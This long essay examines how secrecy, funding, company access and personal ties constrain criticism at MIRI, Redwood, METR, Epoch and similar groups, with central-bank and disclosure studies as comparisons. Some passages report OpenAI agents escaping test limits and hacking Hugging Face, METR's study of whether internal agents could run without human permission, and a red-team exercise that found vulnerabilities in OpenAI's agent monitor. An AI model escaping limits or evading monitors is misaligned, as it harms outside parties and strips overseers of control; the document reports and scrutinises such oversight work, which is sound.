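MIRI is an example of how a reasonable secrecy rule can also make it harder to criticise leaders. In *2018 update our new research directions*, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside MIRI unless it explicitly decided to release them.

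Soares thought that half-formed ideas would help few outsiders and that explaining them would slow the research. He also feared that a theory of how to make AI safe might also show people how to make it more powerful, and he did not think anyone could reliably predict which ideas would do so. OpenAI also said in its charter that it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns, and its policy director, Jack Clark, welcomed MIRI's decision as a useful experiment, as Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported.

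Soares also expected secrecy to reduce self-censorship. He wrote that researchers who planned to publish had been avoiding ideas that might turn out to be dangerous, and that they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everybody knew that nothing would be shared outside. He expected the policy to make it harder to hire, get outside feedback and raise money, since donors would see less of the work. Frank criticism from staff becomes more valuable to donors who can't see the research, because they have to rely more on what its leaders tell them.

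Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, saw the secrecy develop before Soares announced it. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021), she wrote that MIRI told her and her colleagues not to ask one another what they were working on, in case the answer revealed that a secret project existed. They were supposed to go to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. Soares hoped secrecy would free researchers' thinking, but Taylor's account suggests it also isolated them, which would make it hard for an employee to find out whether her colleagues shared her doubts.

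Readers disagreed about whether the rule was sensible. One pointed out that people with military security clearances live with much stricter rules, and another that an organisation has to set up its secrecy before it has a dangerous secret. Taylor replied that MIRI could have let staff say that they were on a secret project without saying which one. This would have protected the research almost as well while letting everyone else talk. That is a good criticism, but her inference that the real motive might be to dominate people by isolating them is much less convincing, because cautious people in a hurry often write rules that are too broad.

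Taylor described pressure of other kinds as well:

- People discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when human-level AI would arrive, on the grounds that discussing it would bring the date closer.
- Executives socially discouraged her from revealing things that would harm the "brand" of MIRI and CFAR.
- Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, objected that a collaborator of Taylor's was causing someone at MIRI to "downvote Eliezer in his head". Taylor understood this as a concern that people would stop agreeing on who their leaders were. Salamon said years later that she had been worried about bias, because the collaborator encouraged only negative judgements.

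Nobody pressured Taylor to sign a non-disclosure agreement, though she wrote that MIRI had pressed members to sign one years earlier, during a legal dispute. She kept quiet for about four years, "to a large degree because I've been afraid", and admitted that some of her fears at the time were unrealistic. She also thought MIRI would probably not have hired her if she had tended to trust her own judgement over the organisation's. If so, MIRI's hiring selected for deference, but she had no rejected applicants to compare herself with.

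Soares replied publicly that Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, but that she had misunderstood some of their conversations. He had hesitated to reply because people might conclude that they couldn't air complaints without a former employer "busting in with critical commentary". Taylor thanked him and linked to his reply from her post.

### Thomas Kwa and the operations contractor

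Thomas Kwa joined a small MIRI research team in September 2022, with Soares as its part-time mentor. A year later, as he was finishing there, he discussed the experience under his own name in *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023). He said that Soares became visibly distressed when he thought people had misunderstood something, and "I think this conditioned us to express less disagreement with him". Kwa had many disagreements with Soares and was too afraid to raise them all. He expected Soares to stop talking to him out of despair, rather than to fire him.

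The secrecy rules made this worse. Kwa's team could share its own ideas with outsiders but needed permission to share anything from Soares. Because the purpose of the project was to absorb how Soares thought, they could rarely tell whose idea was whose. Sharing anything meant a long conversation about where each part had come from, so they mostly didn't share. When they did talk to an outside researcher, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left the project earlier if he had heard them sooner. Kwa said he felt annoyed or angry but did not much resent Soares, who was acting rationally given what he believed. Soares added his own account to the published dialogue, and Kwa told readers it contained important context.

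Kwa's remarks prompted other people to describe their dealings with Soares. Kwa felt this distracted from what he wanted to discuss, including how secrecy slows research, so the discussion moved to a separate public page, *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa’s MIRI Research Experience*.

One of those who spoke had worked in MIRI's office as a contractor in 2017 and 2018. The contractor alleged that Soares had reacted angrily to small mistakes and that the only real option had been to quit. They said they had kept this mostly private for more than five years because they did not want a conflict with someone who seemed exempt from the usual rules, doubted that anyone would listen, and "didn't want to interfere with saving the world". After reading Kwa's post, they decided that the last reason had been a mistake.

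Soares replied that the stories seemed to describe real situations accurately but left out context. He apologised, said he did not remember wanting the contractor to leave, and said he had since reduced the number of people reporting to him. The contractor worried that this calm reply would give readers the wrong idea of what Soares had been like at work.

MIRI's new research manager then thanked the people who had spoken and said they had contributed to a real improvement. The manager wrote that Soares cared deeply about his colleagues but that his skills did not excuse his behaviour. So at least one serving employee could criticise a MIRI leader by name, though this was easier once others had spoken and MIRI had decided to make changes.

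These accounts come from people who chose to speak, so they can't show how common such fears were at MIRI, let alone elsewhere. An anonymous survey of current and former staff would be a much better guide. Still, Soares accepted most of the facts in the accounts, though he had every reason to dispute them. The pressure described came mainly from awkwardness, self-doubt and concern for the mission, none of which would appear in MIRI's contracts.

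Taylor and the contractor both spoke after someone else had. Taylor followed Zoe Curzi, a former member of another group, Leverage Research, who had described her own bad experience there. The contractor followed Kwa. If ten people are each waiting for somebody else to go first, all ten stay silent, and their silence is one sign that nothing is wrong, not ten. When somebody does speak, several complaints can arrive within days, which may look like a coordinated attack even if the complainants have never met.

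### Critics who hid their names

In 2023 a small group calling itself Omega published *Critiques of Prominent AI Safety Labs*, a series about organisations that had received more than $10 million a year. The group's members wrote that they would have liked to sign their work but thought it would be professionally unwise. They criticised Redwood Research for having too few senior machine learning staff and high staff turnover. They also ranked Conjecture, a London company, below most other AI safety organisations as a place to work, partly because of concerns about its chief executive.

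Redwood seems to have seen a draft, because Omega regretted not having time to show the final version to reviewers from outside Redwood. Omega had already spent at least 50 hours on it. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, defended Redwood's Buck Shlegeris under his own name. He called Shlegeris a stronger researcher than most people with doctorates in the field, though weaker at experimental work. Readers can look up Steinhardt's expertise and his ties to Redwood when deciding how far to trust him, which they can't do with Omega.

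*Against anonymous hit pieces*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepted that anonymity can help whistleblowers. But because Omega had questioned people's character and competence, the reply appealed to the principle that the accused may face their accuser, and asked Omega to disclose its funding, affiliations and conflicts of interest. Omega had warned readers not to assume that it was unbiased or had nothing to gain. The warning was honest but of little use to readers who couldn't tell which way Omega was biased. An anonymous critic might be a former employee with first-hand knowledge or a rival for the same grants, and several anonymous critics might be one person.

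Anonymity also weakened the evidence. A reader asked whether Redwood had fired its more experienced researchers or whether they had quit, since people quit far more often. Omega answered that, to its knowledge, Redwood had let them go. Omega had named some former employees in an earlier draft but removed the names to protect their anonymity, and the reader was still confused. A critic's anonymity does little to weaken claims that anyone can check, such as staff numbers or published papers, but it removes nearly all the evidential value of a judgement about somebody's character.

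Hiding their names did not fully protect the critics, who still found the response stressful. Not all of the response was hostile, however. In *Omega's shortform*, a reader called Oli disagreed strongly with what they had written about both Redwood and Conjecture, but offered to help with future posts because he wanted more people to scrutinise such organisations.

### Central bankers who study their own policies

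Economists have measured whether central bank researchers tend to reach conclusions that suit their employer. After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks created money to buy bonds, a policy called quantitative easing (QE), and their own economists studied whether it worked. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) compared these studies with ones by academics, using 54 papers on how much QE had raised output or prices in the United States, Britain and the euro area.

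Every central bank paper that tested the effect of quantitative easing (QE) on output found it statistically significant, but only half of the academic papers did. For a QE programme worth 1% of a country's yearly output, the average paper estimated a peak increase in output of 0.24%. Papers written entirely by central bankers estimated a peak effect about 0.15 percentage points larger than papers by academics did. Central bankers also described their results in more positive language.

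Fabo and colleagues then ranked job titles on a six-point scale and tracked the careers of central bank authors after a paper came out. Of the 33 author-paper pairs in their sample, 19 were followed by a promotion, ten by no change in rank and four by a demotion. An author whose estimate was one standard deviation higher later rose by about 0.6 of a rank more, a little over half the step from economist to senior economist.

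The result is striking, but the sample was tiny, and the effect disappeared when the researchers added authors with no recorded job change within five years. They attribute this to out-of-date CVs. A bank might also promote people who publish well or work hard, and such people might happen to report larger effects. The link survived when the researchers controlled for whether the paper had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, but they had no good way to measure hard work.

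By contrast, the leaders of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, publicly opposed QE. If researchers adapt to their bosses' views, Bundesbank researchers should find smaller effects on output. They did, and their estimates were even smaller than those of academics, but only two Bundesbank papers covered output.

Selection could also produce much of the gap. Economists who believe in government intervention may prefer to work at central banks, while sceptics stay in universities. Fabo and colleagues found no sign that researchers were more favourable to their own bank's programme than to other banks' programmes. That fits a shared outlook among central bankers slightly better than it fits loyalty to one employer, but the test was weak because few papers studied more than one programme.

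Two former Bank of England economists, Weale and Wieladek, disputed the main result in *Fifty shades of QE revisited*. They argued that a few very high estimates had distorted the comparison. When they used methods that give extreme values less weight, the gap shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. They disclosed that their own work was among the 54 papers. In *Fifty shades of QE robust evidence*, Fabo and colleagues answered that the extreme estimates came from respected papers that central bankers quote in speeches, so there was no reason to give them less weight. They found a gap in the same direction across the whole range of estimates, though it was mostly not significant.

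The critics, Weale and Wieladek, wrote that the career finding had held up under their methods, but Fabo and colleagues wrote that the critics had never used those methods to re-examine it. It is safest to treat the finding as plausible but based on one small sample.

Applying these numbers to MIRI or Redwood would be a mistake, because a central bank has many ranks and hundreds of staff, while a nonprofit of ten may have no promotions to offer. But the nonprofit's director has more personal control over a researcher's future, and an advocacy organisation is at least as committed to its public position as a central bank is to QE. If the career effect is real in banks, something similar could happen in small nonprofits through references, invitations and grants.

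Fabo and colleagues also surveyed the heads of research at 54 central banks about how drafts were reviewed. They promised not to publish any individual's answers and received 24 usable replies. A 25th respondent asked to withdraw after the paper first circulated. In nine of the 24 banks, managers reviewed every research paper before release, and in five more they often did. In eight, the board was at least sometimes involved in approving papers. The researchers stressed that such reviews often just make papers better.

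## Evaluators that depend on company access and personal ties

METR takes no money from AI companies, but its 2026 study of Anthropic relied on internal data that only Anthropic could supply, and Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public could see. This is an example of access dependence, in which an evaluator needs models, data or staff time that a company may withdraw.

An evaluator that loses a funder can look for another. METR's *Updates* page reports that METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, from enough donors that it could probably survive losing one. But if Anthropic stopped sharing test scores for its unreleased models, METR could not get them from anyone else. A company loses nothing by refusing access, and the refusal does not appear in the evaluator's accounts. In one respect, depending on a company for access is milder than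 being paid by it, because METR's staff would keep their salaries if Anthropic shut them out, and they could study OpenAI instead or test models that anyone can buy.

Free use of models falls between access and payment. METR accepts "significant free tokens" from the companies for its evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which companies measure and charge for model use. The free tokens are a gift in kind because METR would otherwise have to buy them, but it could do so with donors' money.

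### From invitation to publication

METR's largest study of Anthropic asked how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the scale of the work. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff into the company, and they interviewed Anthropic's people about 15 times. A company can intervene at each stage of a study like this:

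1. It chooses whom to let in. Anthropic welcomed METR, but Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute.
2. It chooses what to hand over, and how quickly. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, although Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the access exceeded METR's expectations. A slow answer can work as well as a refusal if the evaluator has only a few weeks on site.
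3. It may remove passages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information.
4. It may block or delay publication if the contract allows. METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, and it published on 5 November, a week after the work ended, so Anthropic does not seem to have stalled.
5. It decides whether to invite the evaluator again. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

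Anthropic used its power at the second stage as well as the third. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR had reached a conclusion. The reason may have been ordinary, such as a shortage of staff time. But the check could have shown whether Anthropic's use of computing power matched its stated concern for safety. METR could not demand the data, so it could only tell readers that the check was not completed.

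METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was unusually frank about how the evaluator's need for access had affected an earlier project. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had shared their most capable internal models with METR, along with private information about how they used and monitored them. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could on a small scale, but could not have made the operation hard to stop.

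METR wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected how it designed and ran the project:

- Any company could leave without METR telling the public, up to the point where it approved the use of its private information.
- Companies could redact or anonymise that information, and METR told readers only when it considered the change highly relevant to its conclusions.
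- METR had "a relatively high bar" for contesting a redaction.
- It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

METR also left out some unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. METR gave this as an example of how its relationships had affected its judgement, so although a careful author might cut such claims about anyone, METR would presumably have kept some of them if it had not needed the companies' cooperation. This is better evidence of self-censorship than the forum posts about donors, because it comes from the organisation that held back, which had little to gain by admitting it.

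The four named companies stayed to the end, but because a company could leave without public notice, readers would not know if a fifth had started and then left. However, the companies had no right to approve the final report. METR called this an improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit certain reports for approval.

A reader commented below METR's post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluator. That became less true in September 2026, when Anthropic and other companies signed an accord with the White House and pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic now needs an outside evaluator, but not necessarily METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and mentions early talks with others. A company with several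 evaluators to choose from can give the most interesting work to the least troublesome one without telling the others why.

Anthropic announced in the same post that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an independent evaluator cannot hold Anthropic shares or depend on the company financially or operationally. An evaluator who works in Anthropic's office, on Anthropic's computers, with data that Anthropic may withhold, is at best a borderline case of operational independence. The access is still useful because someone inside the building can notice things that the company would not think to send.

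### METR's findings on Anthropic in 2026

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. Scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

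METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the rate at which Anthropic improved its models rose from 1 to 2, AI would have added 0.8 and other causes 0.2, so without AI the rate would have been 1.2 times the old one.

METR stated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers can't check it. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of what might slow the research down, and forecasts. Anthropic said it redacted this information because it was confidential and could help other developers speed up.

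The reason given for the redactions is believable, since a rival would learn a lot from a list of what had and hadn't accelerated Anthropic's research. It also fits the company's public position that the industry should slow down. But the redactions would protect Anthropic from competitors even if it didn't care about safety, so they are weak evidence of its motives.

METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR wrote that the public still had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

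This matters more if another expert would have read the evidence differently. METR reported that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. Brinsa adds that METR's own team did not all agree on the main estimate. A second group with the same documents might therefore have reached a noticeably different figure. Readers also cannot judge how long the acceleration could continue, because the evidence on bottlenecks was redacted.

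A committee of the British Parliament tried to see the full version. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made the work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. The risk of helping rivals is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a much weaker reason not to show it to a few legislators in private. Anthropic could answer that committees sometimes leak and that few politicians could interpret the data. Showing the evidence to a second technical evaluator bound by METR's confidentiality terms would meet both objections.

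The headline finding is a poor test of METR's freedom, because it is hard to say whether Anthropic disliked it. Dario Amodei had already warned in September that AI was increasingly building its successors, and Anthropic was about to list its shares. Some investors would have been pleased that the company was improving its models twice as fast as before, while a regulator might have been alarmed. However, METR does not seem to have expected the result. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR's team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, now on METR's staff, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

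METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report is a better test, since METR criticised the company's own account. In the published report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

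The public sentence was literally consistent with an estimate of 1.97, but 1.97 is only 1.5% below 2, a difference far smaller than the estimate's uncertainty. "Roughly two" would have been more informative, as METR suggested.

The distinction mattered because faster progress has consequences under Anthropic's safety policy. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further under her own name, writing that the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed. Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected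 from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

METR had criticised Anthropic before and kept its access. In March 2026, METR read an unredacted report on one model for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and found the evidence generally clear. But in its next review, in May, METR (2026) wrote of Anthropic's February risk report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". It objected that a staff survey the company relied on was too small and too loosely worded to reveal much about the overall risk. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR access for the eleven-week study.

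An evaluator can evidently tell Anthropic that its reasoning is poor and still be invited back. But none of these criticisms was that the company is harmful or should stop, the kind Oliver Habryka thought riskiest. They also concerned documents that Anthropic had asked METR to examine. It is still unknown whether the company would invite an evaluator back after an unrequested attack on its leaders' honesty.

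### Redwood Research and the Hugging Face breach

According to a letter published by the House of Commons (2026), several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. METR also lists a "brief independent investigation" of the incident among its work.

An outside investigator needs OpenAI's cooperation to examine what its agents did, because the company holds the records. In practice, this gives OpenAI a veto over who investigates, even if it doesn't formally make the choice. The company has a reason to favour someone credible, since a report by an unknown consultant would reassure nobody, and an equally strong reason to avoid anyone likely to call for the company to shut down.

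Redwood already had its large grant from Coefficient, so it did not need a fee from OpenAI to survive, and METR's rules would have barred METR from accepting one. Both therefore had little financial reason to be lenient, though these facts do not establish who paid Redwood's expenses for this investigation. Philanthropic funding also does not give an investigator the right to publish its findings. How much weight the word "independent" deserves depends on the agreement on redactions, which METR's short listing of the investigation does not include.

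More is public about a later exercise. For three weeks, one employee of METR and one of Redwood tried to defeat the system that OpenAI uses to catch misbehaviour by its internal agents. In October METR reported that they had found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working systems, according to Bot Mutiny, but METR had not verified this. The two organisations could therefore publish an unflattering result about OpenAI's safeguards, but by then it described the system as it had stood in July.

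METR and Redwood also have personal ties, as Greenblatt was Redwood's chief scientist before he joined METR. If both organisations approve of an AI company's safeguards, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two groups whose staff had never worked together.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

The dispute over Epoch AI's mathematics test shows what can happen when a company both pays for an evaluation and gets access to its contents. In November 2024 Epoch introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. The problems were new and unpublished so that AI models could not have learned the answers in training.

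Epoch did not at first disclose that OpenAI had funded the work. It added an acknowledgement to its paper on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than about 2%. In January 2025 a LessWrong user complained that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Some contributors said they might not have taken part if they had known.

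Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch, replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the o3 launch. He said that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had access to a large part of the problems and solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train its models on them. Epoch later explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, and that Epoch would withhold the solutions to 50 of them to test models independently.

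No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers. Epoch's lead mathematician for the project said he personally believed the score was legitimate, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. His caution was sensible, because a company can benefit from seeing the problems even if it doesn't train on them, for example by choosing the version of a model that does best on that kind of question.

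When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and reported a score of about 10%, lower than OpenAI's own figure. Epoch gave two innocent explanations at the time: OpenAI might have let the model compute for longer, and the two tests used different sets of problems. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had shown in December. The funding had not stopped Epoch from publishing a result that was unfavourable to the company that paid for the test. But the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding itself when contributors and readers most needed to know about it.

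OpenAI is still a client of Epoch, but most of Epoch's money now comes from Coefficient Giving, whose founding donor was an early investor in Anthropic. Epoch therefore has ties to both companies, which is relevant when comparing its scores for their models.

### Marriages, investments and old colleagues

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. When Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to her and lived in the same house as her brother Dario, who then worked at OpenAI. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the grant arrangement. The Amodeis and several colleagues later left OpenAI to found Anthropic, which they announced in 2021. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in 2024 and joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025.

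These facts mean that for several years one of the most influential grantmakers in AI safety had a family interest in one of the companies his grantees assessed, though they don't show that he steered a grant to help his wife's company. Some of his former staff still recommend grants, and a grantee may reasonably wonder how they would react to an attack on Anthropic. But the tie need not lead to deference. Cotra, who was a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy before she joined METR, publicly wrote that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold.

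Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and he is also the donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund. METR refuses donations from employees of leading AI companies but accepts the fund's grants, so some of its money comes from a major Anthropic investor. The fund also supports SaferAI, which rates how well AI companies manage risk.

SaferAI nevertheless lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 in October 2024, because a new version of the company's safety policy had replaced some precise, measurable commitments with vaguer descriptions. The fund still recommended a grant to SaferAI the following year, so criticising Anthropic, in which Tallinn had invested, did not end his support.

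Anthropic still came first in SaferAI's ratings of July 2025, with 35% to OpenAI's 33%, though SaferAI called both companies' risk management weak. The Future of Life Institute also put Anthropic first in its own index that month, but Tallinn co-founded that institute, so its result is not independent confirmation. Anthropic may well have deserved first place in both, but the rankings would be more convincing alongside one from a group with no ties to Tallinn.

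Some people in the field worry more about friendship than about money. A grant appears in an organisation's accounts, and an evaluator can refuse it or find another donor, but she can't give up a friendship in the same way before starting an evaluation. A friend at Anthropic can also explain the pressures and good intentions behind a doubtful decision, while critics of that decision get no such hearing. The evaluator feels well informed as a result. She would notice an offer of money to soften a paragraph, but she may not notice that she has started to read the company's documents charitably.

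The argument is plausible, but it rests on everyday experience, and nobody has compared the two effects in AI safety. Money can also affect more people, because losing a large grant threatens everybody's job at once, whereas a friendship may bias one team member, whose colleagues can correct her. METR used this kind of check when it studied Anthropic. One team member had discussed a role at the company, received an offer and declined it, so METR disclosed this and had someone without the conflict review that person's work.

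Defenders of such ties usually argue that a small expert field can't avoid them. The people best able to judge how a company trains its models have often trained models themselves, probably at that company or a rival. An evaluator that excluded everyone with a friend, former colleague or past job offer at Anthropic would lose much of its expertise. Accenture's staff may have fewer friends there, but a consulting firm has commercial reasons to keep a large company happy.

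This defence justifies hiring people with ties, but not leaving them in charge of every decision. In September 2026 Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, was taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic. He intended to remain chair of ARIA, a British public body that funds research, much of it related to AI. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest. She asked the British government whether any conflict would be too serious for him to manage by standing aside from particular decisions. Few people at an evaluator are in a position to check its chair's work the way a colleague can check an analyst's.

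## Safeguards: donation rules, disclosure and protection for staff who speak

Most safeguards address only one restraint on what staff can say. A donation rule, for example, limits what donors can threaten, but staff may still stay quiet to protect their references, friendships or access to a company's models. A nonprofit that refuses all money connected to Anthropic can also still have a director who sacks people for disagreeing with her.

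### Refusing money from AI companies and their staff

METR takes no money from AI companies and, according to its *Why donate?*, also refuses gifts that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. The ban on directing gifts matters because wealthy donors often give through a separate charity that holds the money and follows their advice. METR's stated rule was narrower in March 2026, when it told Transformer that it excluded donations from the companies, their executives and the people it worked with directly on major risk decisions, but that in practice it was already much stricter.

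The rule means that METR can publish a harsh report on Anthropic without losing donations from Anthropic's staff. But it covers only where donors work, not what they own. An engineer who left Anthropic last month with $20 million of its shares would not be covered, and METR still accepts grants from the fund of Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in the company. METR's staff are also bound by its own secrecy rules. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how METR sorts information about its funding and its relationships with companies into six levels, from public to internally siloed. A researcher who thought METR was too close to a company might therefore be unable to disclose the evidence.

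METR told Transformer that it had declined donations to protect its impartiality, but did not say how much. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator that builds tools for studying how AI models behave, accepts such donations and publishes their share of its income, which gives some idea of the cost of refusing them. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, updated in November 2026, says that Anthropic employees provided 32% of its 2025 revenue and OpenAI employees provided 6%. Under METR's rule, Transluce would have lost that 38% and needed 61% more from its other sources to replace it.

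If company staff would have supplied the same share of METR's recent fundraising, the sum is:

- Commitments METR raised in six months without them: $71 million
- Total with them: $71m ÷ 0.62 = about $115 million
- Income forgone: about $44 million

This is only a rough guess, since it applies one year of another group's accounts to METR. It could be too high if some donors give to METR because it refuses company money. It could also be too low, since Anthropic's shares began trading publicly only in November and its staff can now sell them much more easily.

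Other groups draw the line in different places:

| Organisation | Money from AI companies | Gifts from their employees |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses money, accepts free tokens | Refuses |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Refuses | Refuses at present |
| AI Now Institute | Refuses all corporate donations | No public rule found |
| Transluce | Allows it, received none in 2025 | Accepts, publishes the share |
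| Apollo Research | Charges market rates for evaluations | No public rule found |
| Epoch AI | Accepts contracts and lists the larger ones | No public rule found |
| Coefficient Giving | No public rule found | No public rule found; seeks large donors |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, MIRI | No public rule found | No published policy in March 2026 |

The last row comes from Transformer, which looked for published policies on gifts from employees of the leading AI companies. A group without a published policy may still refuse such gifts, or may never have been offered one. An Anthropic engineer is unlikely to donate to MIRI, for instance, because MIRI wants companies like Anthropic to stop. Transformer expected Coefficient to benefit from Anthropic employees' donations, and noted that Coefficient invites donors who can give more than $250,000 a year.

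The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and the power of the companies behind it, has refused corporate money since it became independent in 2022. Foundations fund it instead. It is a useful comparison with evaluators whose donors and staff belong to the AI safety movement, although foundations can also have strong views about technology companies.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) defends the opposite approach to METR's. Apollo thinks companies should pay evaluators a fair market price, as they do in more established industries. It refuses work where the payment depends on the result, and it refuses grants or investments from companies it evaluates, so a company can't reward a favourable report with extra funding. But the company can still hire a different evaluator next year, so Apollo, unlike METR, has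 a reason to keep its customers content.

Epoch AI also does paid work for AI companies, and it favours contracts that give it full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It invests part of its own funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. Epoch argues that these investments will give it more money when its work matters most. They also give Epoch, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, a small stake in that progress, though a diversified portfolio is much less worrying than a large holding in one company. Transluce owns no shares in AI developers.

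### Limits on one donor's share, and money without conditions

A nonprofit can also limit how much of its income comes from any single donor. If Coefficient supplied a quarter of Epoch's budget, Epoch could lose that support and still pay most of its staff, so a director would have less reason to worry about offending Coefficient. Finding the other three quarters would be difficult, since other donors gave Epoch only about $2.2 million of the $50.1 million in dated donations it lists since 2022. To bring Coefficient's share down to half, Epoch would have had to raise another $45.6 million elsewhere or turn down the same amount from Coefficient.

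A donation cap works badly if it counts one fortune as several donors. Epoch lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Jaan Tallinn separately, although the fund distributes Tallinn's money. Donors can also share an adviser, so three names on a funders page may reflect one adviser's opinion.

An unrestricted multi-year grant also limits the funder's influence, at least until the director has to think about renewal. AI Now's foundation grants are generally not tied to particular projects, and public donations to METR through Every.org are unrestricted.

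A researcher who brings in her own project grant has some protection from her director, because the money may leave if she does. General support removes that protection, since the director decides which projects it pays for. A donor worried about both its own influence and the director's could give general support and reserve a small part of it for work that staff choose themselves.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

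Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it, but is supposed to make readers trust the advice less. A well-known experiment suggests that this can fail. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked students to estimate the value of jars of coins that they saw briefly from a distance. Advisers, who could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30, sent them a suggested value.

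The researchers paid estimators for accuracy and divided the pairs into three groups. In one, advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and only one of these groups told the estimator so. The approximate averages were:

| Adviser's incentive | Advice | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $16.50 | $14 |
| High estimates, undisclosed | $20 | $17 |
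| High estimates, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Estimators set their estimates about $6 below the advice when they knew of the conflict, compared with $3 when they did not. But disclosure also led advisers to raise their advice by $4, so the estimates still ended up about $1 higher. Advisers earned more after disclosure and estimators earned less.

Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate after disclosure because they expect listeners to discount their advice, or because they feel exaggeration is fairer once listeners have been warned. In 2011, the same three researchers found a similar pattern when participants estimated house prices. That study also supported the idea that people consider biased advice more acceptable after disclosure.

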